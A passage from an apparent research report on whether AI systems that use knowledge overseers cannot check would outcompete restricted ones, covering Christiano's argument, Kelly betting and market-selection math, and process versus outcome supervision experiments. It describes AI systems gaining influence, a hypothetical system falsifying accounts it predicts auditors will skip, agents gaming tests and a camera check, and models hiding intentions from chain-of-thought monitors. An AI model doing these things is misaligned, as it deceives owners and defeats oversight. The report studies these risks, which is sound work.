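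The advantage therefore comes from facts that people can't check but that affect results they can check. Those results must also arrive soon enough and often enough for a system to learn from them. For example, a reputation that brings benefits only after forty years won't influence a system scored on five years of results.

Some facts never affect the score. If a factory causes an illness that nobody traces to it, its profits don't fall. An outcome-optimizing system would ignore the illness and lose nothing. This connects the first two premises, because what people care about only partly overlaps with what helps in competition. A system can be better than any human at noticing facts that affect profit and still ignore facts that matter only to people.

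The comparison with A/B tests also exaggerates what an oversight-restricted design gives up. The A/B-test company loses to its rivals because it ignores its managers' judgment, including hunches they couldn't justify. A human overseer can still use that judgment. For example, an experienced engineer who thinks the code needs tidying can approve the work without a test. The restricted company loses only what the AI system knows that its people don't know and can't confirm. For that loss to be as bad as Christiano fears, the AI system's knowledge would have to exceed that of good managers by as much as theirs exceeds what sales figures show. That may become true of very capable systems, but the example does not establish it.

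Christiano gives other reasons to expect a large gap. Companies depend on the value of their inventions, the meaning of their contracts and the future worth of their relationships. All of these are hard to assess, even though society tries to make business measurable. He thinks hidden facts matter even more in biology, finance, cybersecurity and social engineering (manipulating people to gain access or information).

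Even a bank statement doesn't show who controls the account or what would happen if someone tried to spend the money. A visible gain can also come with hidden harm, such as a leaked secret or an offended ally whose support is important. Rivals can encourage such choices by hiding the harm. Suppose a supplier offers a very low price because its software lets it read the buyer's internal messages. A buyer who can check only prices will choose that supplier. In cases like this, the overseer does worse than someone who just lacks information, because the rival chooses what to hide.

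All this makes premise 2 plausible for some decisions. Christiano called the A/B-test company an "intuition pump" and did not estimate how much the knowledge would be worth. Its value depends on how much it improves decisions and how long the gains accumulate.

### Goals that reward influence

If only the first two premises hold, people who insist on checking miss opportunities. Christiano thinks the danger begins when AI systems use uncheckable facts to pursue ambitious long-term goals that conflict with human flourishing.

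He points out that a system needs access to one particular quantity to promote human flourishing, namely how well things are actually going for people. To be dangerous, it needs access only to some long-term goal that influence helps to achieve.

Learning to make short-term predictions could give a system access to a long-term goal. A model that learns to predict its total reward over the next fifty minutes might also be able to predict it over the next fifty years. A system could use that prediction as a goal, and influence would help because controlling its surroundings would let it secure its reward for longer.

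Transfer may not work so neatly. Christiano suggests that a model might instead be able to predict some other quantity over long periods, one that is natural in the model's internal terms even if people have no word for it. That ability would be enough to create danger but not to promote flourishing, because a quantity that merely resembles flourishing, such as the number of smiles on camera, can rise while people's lives get worse.

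An AI system whose goal is to make paperclips only has to estimate correctly who controls a factory and act on the estimate. People could try to use the same asymmetry by asking an AI system to gather influence for them, since influence is useful for almost any goal, but they would have to confirm that they are the ones who control the factory. If their AI system relies on ownership records instead of its best estimate, the records may list them as owners long after someone else has taken over.

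The asymmetry shows that more of the possible goals lead to danger than to safety. It doesn't show how likely the danger is, because training doesn't choose goals at random. Developers who score a system on hour-long tasks may get one that pursues nothing beyond the hour and could still excel at them. MONA, the method that rewards each step without regard to its later results, is an attempt to produce such a system deliberately.

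Christiano answers that a model will do *something* in situations very unlike its training. He thinks the best reason to expect a model not to plan over long periods is that it lacks the ability and knowledge, and that once it has them, it will probably use them somehow. The essay offers no experiments to support this judgment. He also leaves open whether anyone would want to build such a system or might do so by accident. Of the four premises, this one depends most on guesses about how training works.

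Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether uncheckable knowledge is the real source of the danger. In the Alignment Newsletter, he wrote that he often thinks of alignment as approximating what a human would say after thinking for a very long time. People can check what humans say after a short time, so this approach assumes that human reasoning stays reliable when it continues for much longer. Shah found it reasonably likely that AI systems' reasoning would stay reliable in the same way. In that case, he wrote, the main risk is that an AI system might apply its reasoning to a goal other than the ones people care about. The problem then becomes *intent alignment*, or getting an AI system to try to do what people want.

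A patient who cannot follow a doctor's diagnosis may still be right to accept the treatment, because the doctor is competent and wants the patient to recover. Similarly, if an overseer could confirm that an AI system was trying to help, the system could use everything it knew, and the overseer would lose no competitive advantage by being careful.

But it may also be impossible to check whether a system is trying to help. If the overseer can't tell the answers of a system that is trying to help from those of one that is trying to look helpful, training rewards both equally. Shah's reply is still useful because it replaces thousands of uncheckable facts about code, markets and medicine with one fact about the system. Whether overseers can learn that fact is a question about elicitation.

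### How resources would move

Christiano thinks that if the first three premises are true, the remaining question is whether the systems would take some of civilization's resources or almost all of them.

These AI systems could gain resources without taking them by force, because investors move their money to the fund with better returns, and a company that wins more customers can buy more computers. In the discussion with Dai, Christiano said he was particularly worried about people giving their resources to an unaligned AI system that seemed like a good idea at the time.

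Competition could also favor goals that nobody chose for their merit. In discussing the transfer rule, Hubinger considered what would happen if many people relied on transfer and hoped for the best. The advantage would go to those whose goals happened to transfer correctly. Suppose a hundred organizations trained AI systems in the same way, each with a different goal. If a few of the systems pursued exactly the goal their owners wanted and the others pursued something slightly different, the owners of those few would gain on the rest. Hubinger acknowledged that human values are probably less likely to transfer correctly than the goals of most AI systems.

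Christiano noted that a large majority can do more than copy a minority's strategies. It can also stop the minority from doing something bad. So even if premises 1 to 3 are true, premise 4 fails if the people who hold most of the resources notice the problem and coordinate to stop it. Uncheckable knowledge makes the problem harder to notice, because a system that is gaining influence by methods nobody can evaluate may look from the outside like an unusually well-run business.

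Shah had a different doubt, about the starting point of the 99-to-1 argument. Commenting on the strategy-stealing essay, he agreed that humans who had solved alignment, controlled 99% of resources and were not fighting each other would probably keep at least 99%. But he was a little confused about how the world would get there. He usually worried about people deploying AI systems without having solved alignment, and he would expect unaligned systems to get most of the resources then. He could imagine the 99-to-1 split if people had mostly solved alignment and a few unaligned systems appeared by accident or through malice.

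His doubt matters for uncheckable knowledge because the incentive to use it is strongest before anyone has solved alignment. A company that gives up oversight to gain on its competitors starts as one of many companies with the same reason to do so, not as a hostile 1% facing a united 99%.

### Is the disadvantage unavoidable?

Christiano saw no obvious solution but thought enough approaches were promising to make the problem exciting to work on. Others have argued that the conflict between checking and performance is more fundamental.

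According to a review of *Inaccessible Information* on the Alignment Forum, apparently by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, there is probably an inherent tradeoff between safety and performance. The review compares two AI systems. A paperclip maximizer reasons directly about how to make the most paperclips and uses everything it knows. A system trained by the imitation version of IDA, in which a model learns to copy a human who has AI assistants, reasons about what such a human would come up with. Because of this extra step, the second system is at a disadvantage even if it imitates perfectly.

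Suppose both kinds of system look for a cancer drug, and both have learned from millions of molecules that a certain compound will probably work. The system that reasons directly recommends the compound. The imitating system predicts what a human team would recommend. If the team would never have thought of the compound, a correct prediction will name a different drug, and what the system learned about the compound won't affect its answer.

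The reviewer expects any method of unlocking such knowledge to either create a new opportunity for attack or cause a new loss of performance. The reviewer therefore hopes to gain time for people to build defenses. This would require a period in which aligned superhuman systems are in use and no one has deployed an unaligned system powerful enough to transform the world.

The detour is a real disadvantage of imitation, but its size depends on the question the system has to answer. If the question is what the team would conclude *after seeing the best available evidence*, the system can use its knowledge of the compound to suggest a laboratory test, and the team recommends the compound after seeing the result. The test still takes time, and the system still can't use knowledge that no available evidence could show people. When a certificate exists, the detour disappears, because the checker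 examines the answer and nobody has to predict what a human would have said. The review gives a good reason to expect a trade-off where human judgment sets the standard, but it doesn't prove that one exists for every task.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a stronger claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that people can't look at an advanced AI system's output and tell whether the consequences will be good. His first reason is that the output takes effect in the real world, which is too large and too poorly understood for people to trace all the consequences. His second is that a system smarter than people in some field considers options they would never think of. Someone can read a list of DNA sequences letter by letter, for example, without finding out what an organism built from them would do.

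Yudkowsky considers it essential to stop anyone from destroying the world with AI. He holds that any AI output powerful enough to do this would be too complex for humans to make safe by checking it. If he is right, overseers can't solve the problem by accepting a somewhat slower or more expensive system, because any system they could check would be too weak for the task.

People can check some things well enough without foreseeing every consequence. Engineers approve bridges without predicting every vehicle that will cross them, but a bridge designer is rarely much cleverer than the inspector and hardly ever trying to hide a flaw. A check on a superhuman system has to meet a much harder standard, because it must be sound even against designs that the system has chosen to get past it.

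Yudkowsky's claim is weaker as an objection to long sequences of smaller results, in which no single output would have to be powerful enough to protect the world. Amplification depends on the hope that people can check one modest result, use it to check a slightly harder one, and continue until they can evaluate results they couldn't have evaluated at the start.

His standard also differs from competitiveness, because an oversight-restricted system could keep up with its rivals in medicine, engineering and finance and still be unable to stop one reckless developer.

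## How much an advantage in information is worth

Much of the theory for calculating what uncheckable facts are worth to a competitor dates from the 1950s, when mathematicians studied how to compare experiments and how gamblers should use inside information. A modest advantage in information can produce enormous gains if its holder keeps reinvesting the winnings. But a fairly small penalty for using the information can cancel the advantage if it is imposed often enough.

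### Why more information does no harm on average

Suppose a company has to prepare for one of two equally likely events and has a signal that is right 70% of the time. Its competitor has a signal that is right 60% of the time. The company can make its signal as poor as the competitor's by reversing it at random one time in four, since 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6. So it can match, on average, any result the competitor can get. The competitor can't raise its own signal to 70% this way, because adding noise only makes the signal less accurate.

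The statistician David Blackwell made this idea precise. One signal is *more informative* than another if it allows at least as good an expected result in every decision problem. One signal is a *garbling* of another if someone who sees the second could produce the first by adding random noise. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that a signal is always at least as informative as its garblings. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that this is because someone who sees more can always ignore some of the information. The converse, that a less informative signal must be a garbling of the more informative one, was harder to prove. Blackwell at first proved it only for two possible states of the world. After others had extended the result, Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a proof that also covers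 signals with infinitely many possible values.

For an AI system, let C be the information its overseer can check and K the information its overseer can't check. If V is the best expected result the system can achieve, then

V(C, K) ≥ V(C)

because the system is free to ignore K. The two sides are equal if K would never change what the system does. Someone who carries an umbrella every day gains nothing from a weather forecast.

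More information can leave a decision maker worse off, judged by their own goal. It may cost more than the better decisions bring in. The decision maker may also misunderstand how the information relates to the facts, and a bettor who trusts a worthless tip does worse than one who never heard it. Information can also hurt if other people react to the decision maker having it. An insurer would refuse to sell flood cover to a homeowner known to have perfect forecasts.

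Many pairs of signals can't be ranked. An AI system may have studied the accounts of every public company, while an engineer knows what her colleagues plan to change next month. Each has information the other lacks, so which does better depends on the decision. The inequality compares a system with *the same system* limited to what its overseer can check. It doesn't show that an unrestricted system beats a restricted one that works with knowledgeable people.

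### From information to growth

Blackwell's result gives the direction of the advantage but not its size. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, J. L. Kelly (1956) showed how to measure the size when gains compound. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before other people hear them. The teams are equally matched, so the gambler can bet at even odds. If the wire is never wrong, he stakes all his capital on every game and doubles it each time.

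Now suppose the wire is right with probability *q* and wrong with probability *p* = 1 − *q*. Staking everything still gives the highest average capital, but that average comes from a tiny chance of an unbroken run of wins. The gambler will almost certainly go broke. Suppose instead that he stakes a fraction *f* of his capital each time. After W wins and L losses, his capital is

V = V₀ (1 + *f*)^W (1 − *f*)^L

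Kelly measured growth by the average base-2 logarithm of the change per bet, so a growth rate of 1 bit means that capital doubles with every bet. Over a long series, the gambler wins a share *q* of the bets, and the growth rate is

G = *q* log₂(1 + *f*) + *p* log₂(1 − *f*)

To find the best stake, set the derivative with respect to *f* to zero. This gives *q*/(1 + *f*) = *p*/(1 − *f*), so *f* = *q* − *p*. Then 1 + *f* = 2*q* and 1 − *f* = 2*p*, and the growth rate becomes

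G = 1 + *q* log₂ *q* + *p* log₂ *p* = 1 − H(*p*)

H(*p*) is the *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the gambler still is after hearing the wire. It is 1 bit if the wire is no better than a coin toss and 0 if the wire is never wrong.

The same reasoning works for any number of outcomes and any odds, provided that the bookmaker takes no cut. Let *p*(*s*) be the chance of outcome *s*, *o*(*s*) the payout per dollar, and *a*(*s*|*r*) the share of capital the gambler puts on *s* after seeing signal *r*. Then

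G = Σ *p*(*s*) log₂ *o*(*s*) + Σ *p*(*s*, *r*) log₂ *a*(*s*|*r*)

The first sum depends on the odds, which the gambler can't change. The second is largest when he divides his money in proportion to the probabilities given the signal. It then equals −H(S|R), where H(S|R) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once he has seen the signal. A gambler without the signal gets −H(S) instead. The signal therefore raises the growth rate by

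H(S) − H(S|R) = I(S; R)

This quantity is the *mutual information* between the signal and the outcome, which is how much the signal reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Erkip and Cover (1998) likewise measure the value of side information in a stock market by how much it increases the best achievable growth rate.

### A 60% signal against a 70% signal

Suppose two AI systems bet on the same series of events at even odds. One may use only a signal its overseer can check, which is right 60% of the time. The other uses a signal its overseer can't check, which is right 70% of the time. The checkable signal is the uncheckable one with random errors added, so the second system would gain nothing by using both. Each system stakes the fraction of its money that Kelly's formula recommends.

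| | Checkable signal | Uncheckable signal |
|---|---|---|
| How often it is right | 60% | 70% |
| Share of capital staked | 20% | 40% |
| Growth per bet | 0.029 bits | 0.119 bits |
| $1 after 100 bets | about $7.50 | about $3,700 |

The dollar figures assume that each signal is right exactly as often as expected. The difference in growth is about 0.09 bits per bet, which makes the second system about 500 times as rich as the first after 100 bets. Actual results vary with luck, but the second system finishes behind the first less than one time in 20.

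Ten percentage points of accuracy have such a large effect partly because growth is roughly proportional to the square of a signal's advantage over a coin toss. A 70% signal is twice as far from 50% as a 60% signal, so its growth rate is about four times as high.

Reinvestment has an even larger effect. Kelly also described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He would expect to be $40 ahead after 100 weeks with the better signal and $20 with the worse one. A company whose growth depends mainly on factory space or the number of customers is more like this gambler than like one who can always bet more.

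The accuracies in the example are invented, and a smaller difference would matter much less. If the uncheckable signal were right 61% of the time instead of 70%, the second system would have only about 1.5 times as much capital after 100 bets.

The restricted system's growth rate might also catch up. Suppose its overseer learns to check the better signal after ten bets. The two systems then grow at the same rate, and the unrestricted system stays about 1.9 times as rich as the restricted one. The loss from the delay is permanent, but the ratio keeps growing only if new uncheckable knowledge keeps appearing.

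Overconfidence can reverse the result. If the second system believes its signal is right 90% of the time when it is right only 70% of the time, it stakes 80% of its capital on each bet. After 100 bets, it typically has less than a thousandth of the money it started with. It does worse than the restricted system whenever it believes the signal is right more than about 84% of the time. Checking can therefore be useful even to people who care only about growth, if it shows how far to trust a signal.

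### What would cancel the advantage

The better signal multiplies capital by an extra factor of 1.064 per bet, since 2^0.0897 ≈ 1.064. To cancel this advantage, a charge would have to take about 6% of the second system's capital with every bet. The charge could be an insurance premium, a higher interest rate from lenders who distrust the system, or the cost of extra security.

Whether 6% is large depends on how often the company bets. If each bet is its main investment decision of the year, the charge is 6% of everything it owns, every year. If it bets every day, it would pay 6% a day, far more than any insurer or tax authority would charge. But a company is less likely to have an advantage as large as ten percentage points in decisions it makes every day against alert competitors. For a 61% signal, a charge of about 0.4% per bet cancels the advantage.

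The charge must also fall only on the system that uses uncheckable knowledge, because a charge on both systems reduces the advantage without removing it. Suppose a bookmaker keeps a fifth of all the money that both systems bet, so that a winning dollar returns $1.60 instead of $2. The restricted system should then stop betting, because a 60% chance of $1.60 is worth only 96 cents. The other system can still grow, though more slowly, and after 100 bets it is about 3.5 times as rich as the restricted one.

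A risk of disaster can do the same work as a charge. Losing 90% of its capital costs a bettor log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits of growth. If this happens with probability *r* on each bet, the advantage disappears when

3.32*r* = 0.0897

so *r* is about 2.7%, or one disaster in every 37 bets. For a company, the disaster could be a hidden fraud, a security failure, or an AI system that diverts the company's money to a goal of its own.

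The average loss from this risk is 2.4% of capital per bet, much less than the 6% charge. Rare large losses harm growth more than regular small ones, because capital has to grow tenfold to make up for a 90% loss. If the disaster took half the capital, the break-even risk would be about 9%. If it took all the capital, any constant risk, however small, would eventually wipe out the bettor.

So owners who bear the whole loss and know the risk have a selfish reason to be careful. But it may be impossible to check the risk of disaster. At a risk of 2.7% per bet, about 58% of owners would see no disaster in their first 20 bets, and by then they would typically be at least three times as rich as their cautious competitors. To everyone else, they would seem to have made a good decision. Owners also have less reason to care about losses that fall on other people, so legal liability could matter for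 those losses.

### Whether markets reward better beliefs

Kelly's gambler bets at odds that stay the same however rich he becomes. But companies trade with each other, and prices change as some of them grow. Economists have long argued about whether competition still moves resources to the people with the best information when prices change this way.

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian argued that markets select companies by the profits they actually make, whatever reasoning or motives produced them. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they choose at random. Only one road has gas stations, so the travelers on the other roads soon run out of fuel. Those still moving may look wise, although they didn't know which road had gas. By this standard, an AI system that can't explain its decisions does as well as one that can, if both make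 the same profit.

Alchian stressed that a company only has to do better than its actual competitors, even if all of them perform poorly. A company that lets its AI systems act only on knowledge overseers can check is therefore not at a competitive disadvantage from that restriction until a competitor uses knowledge they can't check.

Milton Friedman argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that selection is a reason to treat companies as if they maximized profits. Companies that act this way gain resources and expand, while the rest lose resources and can survive only if someone supplies more from outside.

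Blume and Easley later tested this intuition on traders with different beliefs. In an example from their 2008 survey, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, each trader divides savings between two possible events in proportion to how likely the trader thinks they are. Suppose one trader gives event A a 70% chance and another gives it 60%. If A happens, the first trader's wealth relative to the second's is multiplied by 0.7/0.6. If it doesn't, the multiplier is 0.3/0.4. Prices affect both traders equally, so they drop out of the comparison. If A happens 70% of the time, the first trader eventually owns almost everything.

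Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved a much more general theorem. It covers economies whose total resources stay within fixed limits and whose markets are *complete*, meaning people can trade claims on every possible event. If all traders are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, traders whose beliefs stay wrong lose their share of the economy in the long run. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, explain that people sell claims on futures they consider impossible and use the money to buy claims on futures they expect, so a trader with wrong beliefs sells the claims that will pay.

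Patience can outweigh accuracy. Each trader in the simple case has a survival index

log₂ β − D

where β measures patience and D measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. Traders with less than the highest index disappear. In the example with two events, β is the share of wealth a trader saves each period. If the accurate trader saves 96% and the mistaken one saves 99%, the indexes are about −0.059 and −0.046, so the mistaken trader wins. An AI system that saved everything for long-term influence would have the same advantage over people.

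The theorem can fail when markets are incomplete. Blume and Easley describe optimists who push up the price of an asset. Traders with correct beliefs see that it is a bad investment, so they sensibly spend more now and save less. The optimists save more and eventually own the market. *Selection in asset markets* describes some models in which prices can even end up reflecting the worst information any trader has.

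Two other assumptions of the theorem fit advanced AI poorly. The first is that the economy does not grow without limit, whereas many people expect AI to speed up growth. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) found in *Market selection* that survival can depend on how traders' forecast errors compare with their attitudes to risk, and Blume and Easley, in their survey, trace results of this kind to economies that grow without limit. The second assumption, as the economist Thomas Norman points out, is that the economy's path is given, but a powerful AI system might change the events it was predicting.

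Better information is also different from better beliefs. If traders can work out from prices what the best-informed trader knows, they can use that knowledge without discovering it themselves. A fund restricted by oversight may be unable to evaluate its competitor's model, but it can still see the price rise when the competitor buys. The survey calls the evidence thin on whether better-informed traders drive out the others. In one elaborate model, they do under some conditions. In another, informed traders have to pay for their information, and uninformed traders survive.

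*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) also studies companies. When companies can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings, those that maximize profits take over, given equally patient owners and a few technical conditions. When companies can raise money from investors who disagree about which ones are profitable, badly run companies can last indefinitely. Selection then acts on the investors, because a company survives as long as the people who believe in it have money. In incomplete markets, those people may grow richer even if they are wrong.

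AI developers resemble the companies with outside investors. They raise large sums from people who disagree about what their systems will be worth, and nobody can buy a claim on most of the events that matter, such as whether a system's unexplained judgment will still be good in ten years. A developer, careful or reckless, can therefore survive for a long time with a somewhat worse product if investors believe in it. A trading fund that reinvests its own profits is much more like Kelly's gambler, and so is a business that pays for AI out of its earnings and competes every day on the quality of its decisions. Competition is likely to reward knowledge that no overseer can check sooner and more reliably in these businesses than among AI developers.

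### Whose goal the information serves

Blackwell's theorem guarantees that extra information won't lower the decision maker's expected result, measured by the decision maker's own goal. If an AI system makes the decisions and its goal differs from its owner's, the owner has no such guarantee.

Suppose a company scores an AI system by reported profit. If the system manages an account honestly, the company earns and reports $10 million. If it falsifies the account, the company loses $5 million but reports a profit of $20 million. Auditors examine half of all accounts, and when they find a false one, the company has to report a loss of $30 million instead. As long as the system doesn't know which accounts the auditors will examine, falsifying earns it an average score of −$5 million, so it stays honest.

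The system then learns to predict which accounts the auditors will examine, and falsifies the others. Its average score rises from $10 million to $15 million per account, as expected from the theorem. But the company's true average profit falls from $10 million to $2.5 million, so the system's added knowledge leaves the owner worse off.

Investors who see only the reports would move their money to this company. Selection by real profit would eventually work against it, but real profit doesn't determine whose goal the money will serve either. In Kelly's model, the gambler owns the capital and decides how to spend it. The owner of an AI system gets the full benefit of what it knows if the system shares the owner's goal. A system with a goal of its own may make the company 500 times as rich as a competitor and then spend the money on something the owner didn't want.

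## What checkable reasoning costs in training experiments

Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2020 reply to Christiano's *Inaccessible Information* that if people built AI systems from parts they understood, they would know why a system worked and would not have to judge it by its behavior alone. Christiano had described this approach as hoping to find some other way to produce powerful AI. Flint found that description strange because engineers already designed airplanes, railroads, microwaves and solar panels this way, and machine learning is the exception. He compared machine learning to a chopstick factory in which one department makes sticks of various shapes and a separate department sends back only a score for each stick.

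Christiano agreed that the success of design in other fields is a reason for hope, but said that in AI such approaches are "being badly outperformed by search", by which he meant training. He thought design might catch up once AI systems became the designers, because design could then use large amounts of computing power, as search already does. In the meantime, he preferred to prepare for the case where search keeps its lead.

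The size of that lead depends on which part of a system people design. One reader of the exchange compared two DeepMind programs that play Go. AlphaZero learned to judge positions, but its programmers supplied the rules it used to look ahead. Its successor, MuZero, also learned a model of the game and was only somewhat stronger. Another reader raised the harder problem that people could understand every part of a learning system when they switch it on and still not know what it later learns from reading a book. That knowledge becomes part of the system, though nobody designed it.

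Researchers have mostly experimented with a compromise in which training still produces the model, but they impose conditions on the reasoning it writes down. The resulting change in accuracy is a first measurement of how much performance is lost by making reasoning checkable.

### Grading the steps or the answer

Language models solve hard problems more reliably if they write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Trainers can grade either the final answer alone (outcome supervision) or each step (process supervision).

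Suppose a shop has three boxes of twelve eggs and five eggs break. A model writes that 3 × 12 = 38 and that 38 − 5 = 31. Both steps are wrong, but the errors cancel, so the final answer of 31 is right. This solution gets full marks under outcome supervision but is marked down at the first step under process supervision.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared feedback on each reasoning step with feedback on only the final answer, using grade-school math problems. Both methods led to about the same share of right answers, and outcome-based feedback needed less human labeling. In the best earlier system, 14.0% of the solutions with a right answer contained a reasoning error. The DeepMind team reduced this to 3.4%, but only by using human grades for the steps or a trained grader that imitated such grades.

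One of their findings bears on Christiano's idea of transfer. They trained a grader only to predict whether a solution's final answer was right, but its scores agreed more closely with human grades of the steps than with the labels it had learned from. In simple arithmetic, judging the steps is apparently a good way to predict whether the answer is right, so the grader learned about the steps without being trained on them. The researchers could confirm this because people can follow simple arithmetic.

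In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI compared two ways of training a model to grade solutions to competition mathematics problems. They trained one grader on people's labels for about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the other on whether final answers were correct. Another model then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and each grader picked the solution it rated highest. The step grader's choice was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the answer grader and 69.6% for taking the most common answer without a grader. Lightman and colleagues called this a negative alignment tax because grading the steps, the safer method, was also more accurate.

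The two graders had learned from different sets of solutions, so the 6-point gap is hard to interpret. Process supervision still did better in a smaller experiment that removed this difference and used a large grader in place of the human labelers. But the team used the graders only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, and it is during such training that a model can learn to exploit a grader's mistakes.

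In both studies, people could follow every step and look up every answer, so the results don't show how process supervision affects a model's performance when the model has knowledge its overseer can't check.

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), of the nonprofit research lab Ought, gave a different reason to expect process supervision to compete well. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, they pointed to long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research, where the outcome arrives after many years or never. Outcome supervision therefore has very little training data for these tasks. People can still break such a task into steps they understand and judge each one, and developers can use those judgments to train a system through process supervision.

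This reverses Christiano's prediction for an important group of tasks, but it has two weaknesses. First, an analysis of a pension reform can consist of sixty sensible steps and still reach the wrong conclusion, so grading the steps makes a system only as good as its graders' idea of a sensible step. Second, a system that learned from results on short tasks may carry some of that skill over to long ones, and so compete on them without ever having seen how one turned out.

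### Training on outcomes after 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using outcome supervision to train a model called R1-Zero (*DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The model earned rewards for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the expected format, but nobody graded its reasoning steps. During training, the share of problems it solved in one attempt on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It also began to write longer solutions and recheck its own work.

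DeepSeek had also tried process reward models, which are trained to grade individual reasoning steps, and listed them among its failed attempts for three reasons. First, a step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, checking whether a step is right is difficult because automatic labels were poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a model trained against another model's grades learns to exploit the grader, which developers then have to retrain. DeepSeek granted that such graders help to choose among finished answers, as Lightman and colleagues had used them, but did not find the benefit worth the extra computation in large-scale training.

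One company's failure doesn't prove that the method can't work. DeepSeek also worked mainly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the final result and outcome supervision works best.

In the same project, R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning and was hard to follow. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. Its tests showed that the reward made performance slightly worse, but the company kept it because people prefer text they can read. So a developer in a very competitive market accepted slightly worse performance for readable reasoning, though to please users and not to help overseers.

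Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) asked in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* whether outcome supervision has a built-in disadvantage. Suppose a task has H steps with rewards r₁, r₂, …, r_H. Process supervision reveals each reward, while outcome supervision reveals only the total:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H

With outcome supervision, a learner sees only the total reward and has to work out which steps deserve the credit. Jia and colleagues proved that, if the training data cover the relevant situations well enough, outcome supervision needs more examples than process supervision by at most a polynomial factor in H, the number of steps. If that factor were H², for example, going from ten steps to twenty would multiply it by 4, whereas an exponential factor of 2^H would grow 1,024-fold.

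A polynomial factor can still be large, since H² is 10,000 for a task of a hundred steps. The theorem also addresses only how much data a learner needs, so it doesn't guarantee that the final score measures what people want.

Jia and colleagues also proved a second result, which matters more for oversight. A trainer who can let a model continue from any point and see the final result can calculate good rewards for individual steps from those results alone. The reward for a step is its *advantage*, which is how much better the expected final result is after that step than after the model's usual behavior at that point.

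Grading steps doesn't by itself keep a system checkable. A step with a high advantage may work for reasons nobody understands, and a trainer who rewards it for that advantage is still rewarding outcomes, one step at a time. Process supervision restricts a system to checkable reasoning only if someone understands the steps and grades them on that basis.

By 2026, safety advice had moved away from grading written reasoning at all. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers prefer, all else equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice". It calls monitoring AI systems by reading their reasoning promising but fragile. Jordan Taylor, a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave similar advice when he presented the Institute's May 2026 report on oversight. He said developers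 should keep the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, so that they have an independent check.

If a model is rewarded for reasoning that a grader likes, the text partly reflects the grader's preferences, which makes it less useful as evidence of how the model reasons. Kirchner and colleagues warned in 2024 that any training pressure on the chain of thought might limit performance and make a model more likely to hide its intentions.

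Under this approach, trainers reward results and overseers read the reasoning afterwards. This barely reduces performance, because nobody restricts what the model learns. But the design is no longer oversight-restricted as this report uses the term, since the model can act on anything that raises its score, whether or not its written reasoning mentions it. In practice, developers also monitor actions, run behavioral tests and examine the numbers inside the model, according to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

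### Rewarding only steps approved in advance

MONA, described earlier, keeps the grading of steps and prevents later results from affecting it. In symbols, an ordinary agent at step *t* learns to maximize everything it will earn from then on:

r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

Under MONA it learns to maximize

r_t + a_t

where a_t is the overseer's advance estimate of how useful the step will be. A reward at step 5 never changes what the agent learns about step 2.

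Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments. The first was the loan task described earlier.

In the second environment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Its final reward depended on whether the program passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass, so its reward rose while its programs got worse. With MONA, the overseer judged the tests when the model wrote them, and the program's later success did not affect that judgment. The model therefore had no incentive to write weak tests, and its programs were better than the ordinarily trained model's.

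The third was a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The designers wanted only one box in the hole and used a simulated camera to end the game when a box arrived. The ordinary agent learned to defeat this check and put in more boxes, while the MONA agent put in one and stopped.

In these experiments, the ordinary agents earned more of the reward measured in training, but the MONA agents did better at what the designers wanted. A customer who sees only the measured reward would choose the ordinary agent.

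In each environment, though, the researchers made sure that the long strategy the overseer would miss was a bad one. Because none contained a good strategy that the overseer couldn't foresee, the experiments show what MONA prevents but can't show how much performance it gives up. They were also short, with only two stages in each language-model task. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't stop an agent from exploiting a flaw in the reward for a single step.

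A fuller test would have to measure how often the plans an overseer doesn't understand are good ones. Suppose the overseer approves a familiar plan that is really worth 5. A plan the overseer doesn't understand scores 10 in training, so an ordinary agent will choose it. If the plan is a clever idea, it is really worth 10. If it exploits a flaw in the score, it does harm and is worth −5. Let *p* be the share of such plans that are clever ideas. The ordinary agent gets 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) on average, which is better than the familiar plan only when *p* is above two-thirds. The published experiments correspond to *p* = 0, where every such plan exploits a flaw. In the particle accelerator and Move 37 cases, the plan was good. Nobody has measured *p* in real work, and it probably differs a great deal between, say, chip design and sales.

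### The legibility tax

An experiment by Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI gives the clearest measurement of what AI systems lose when they are trained to make their reasoning checkable. They used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school math problems with known answers, including 100,000 written by ChatGPT.

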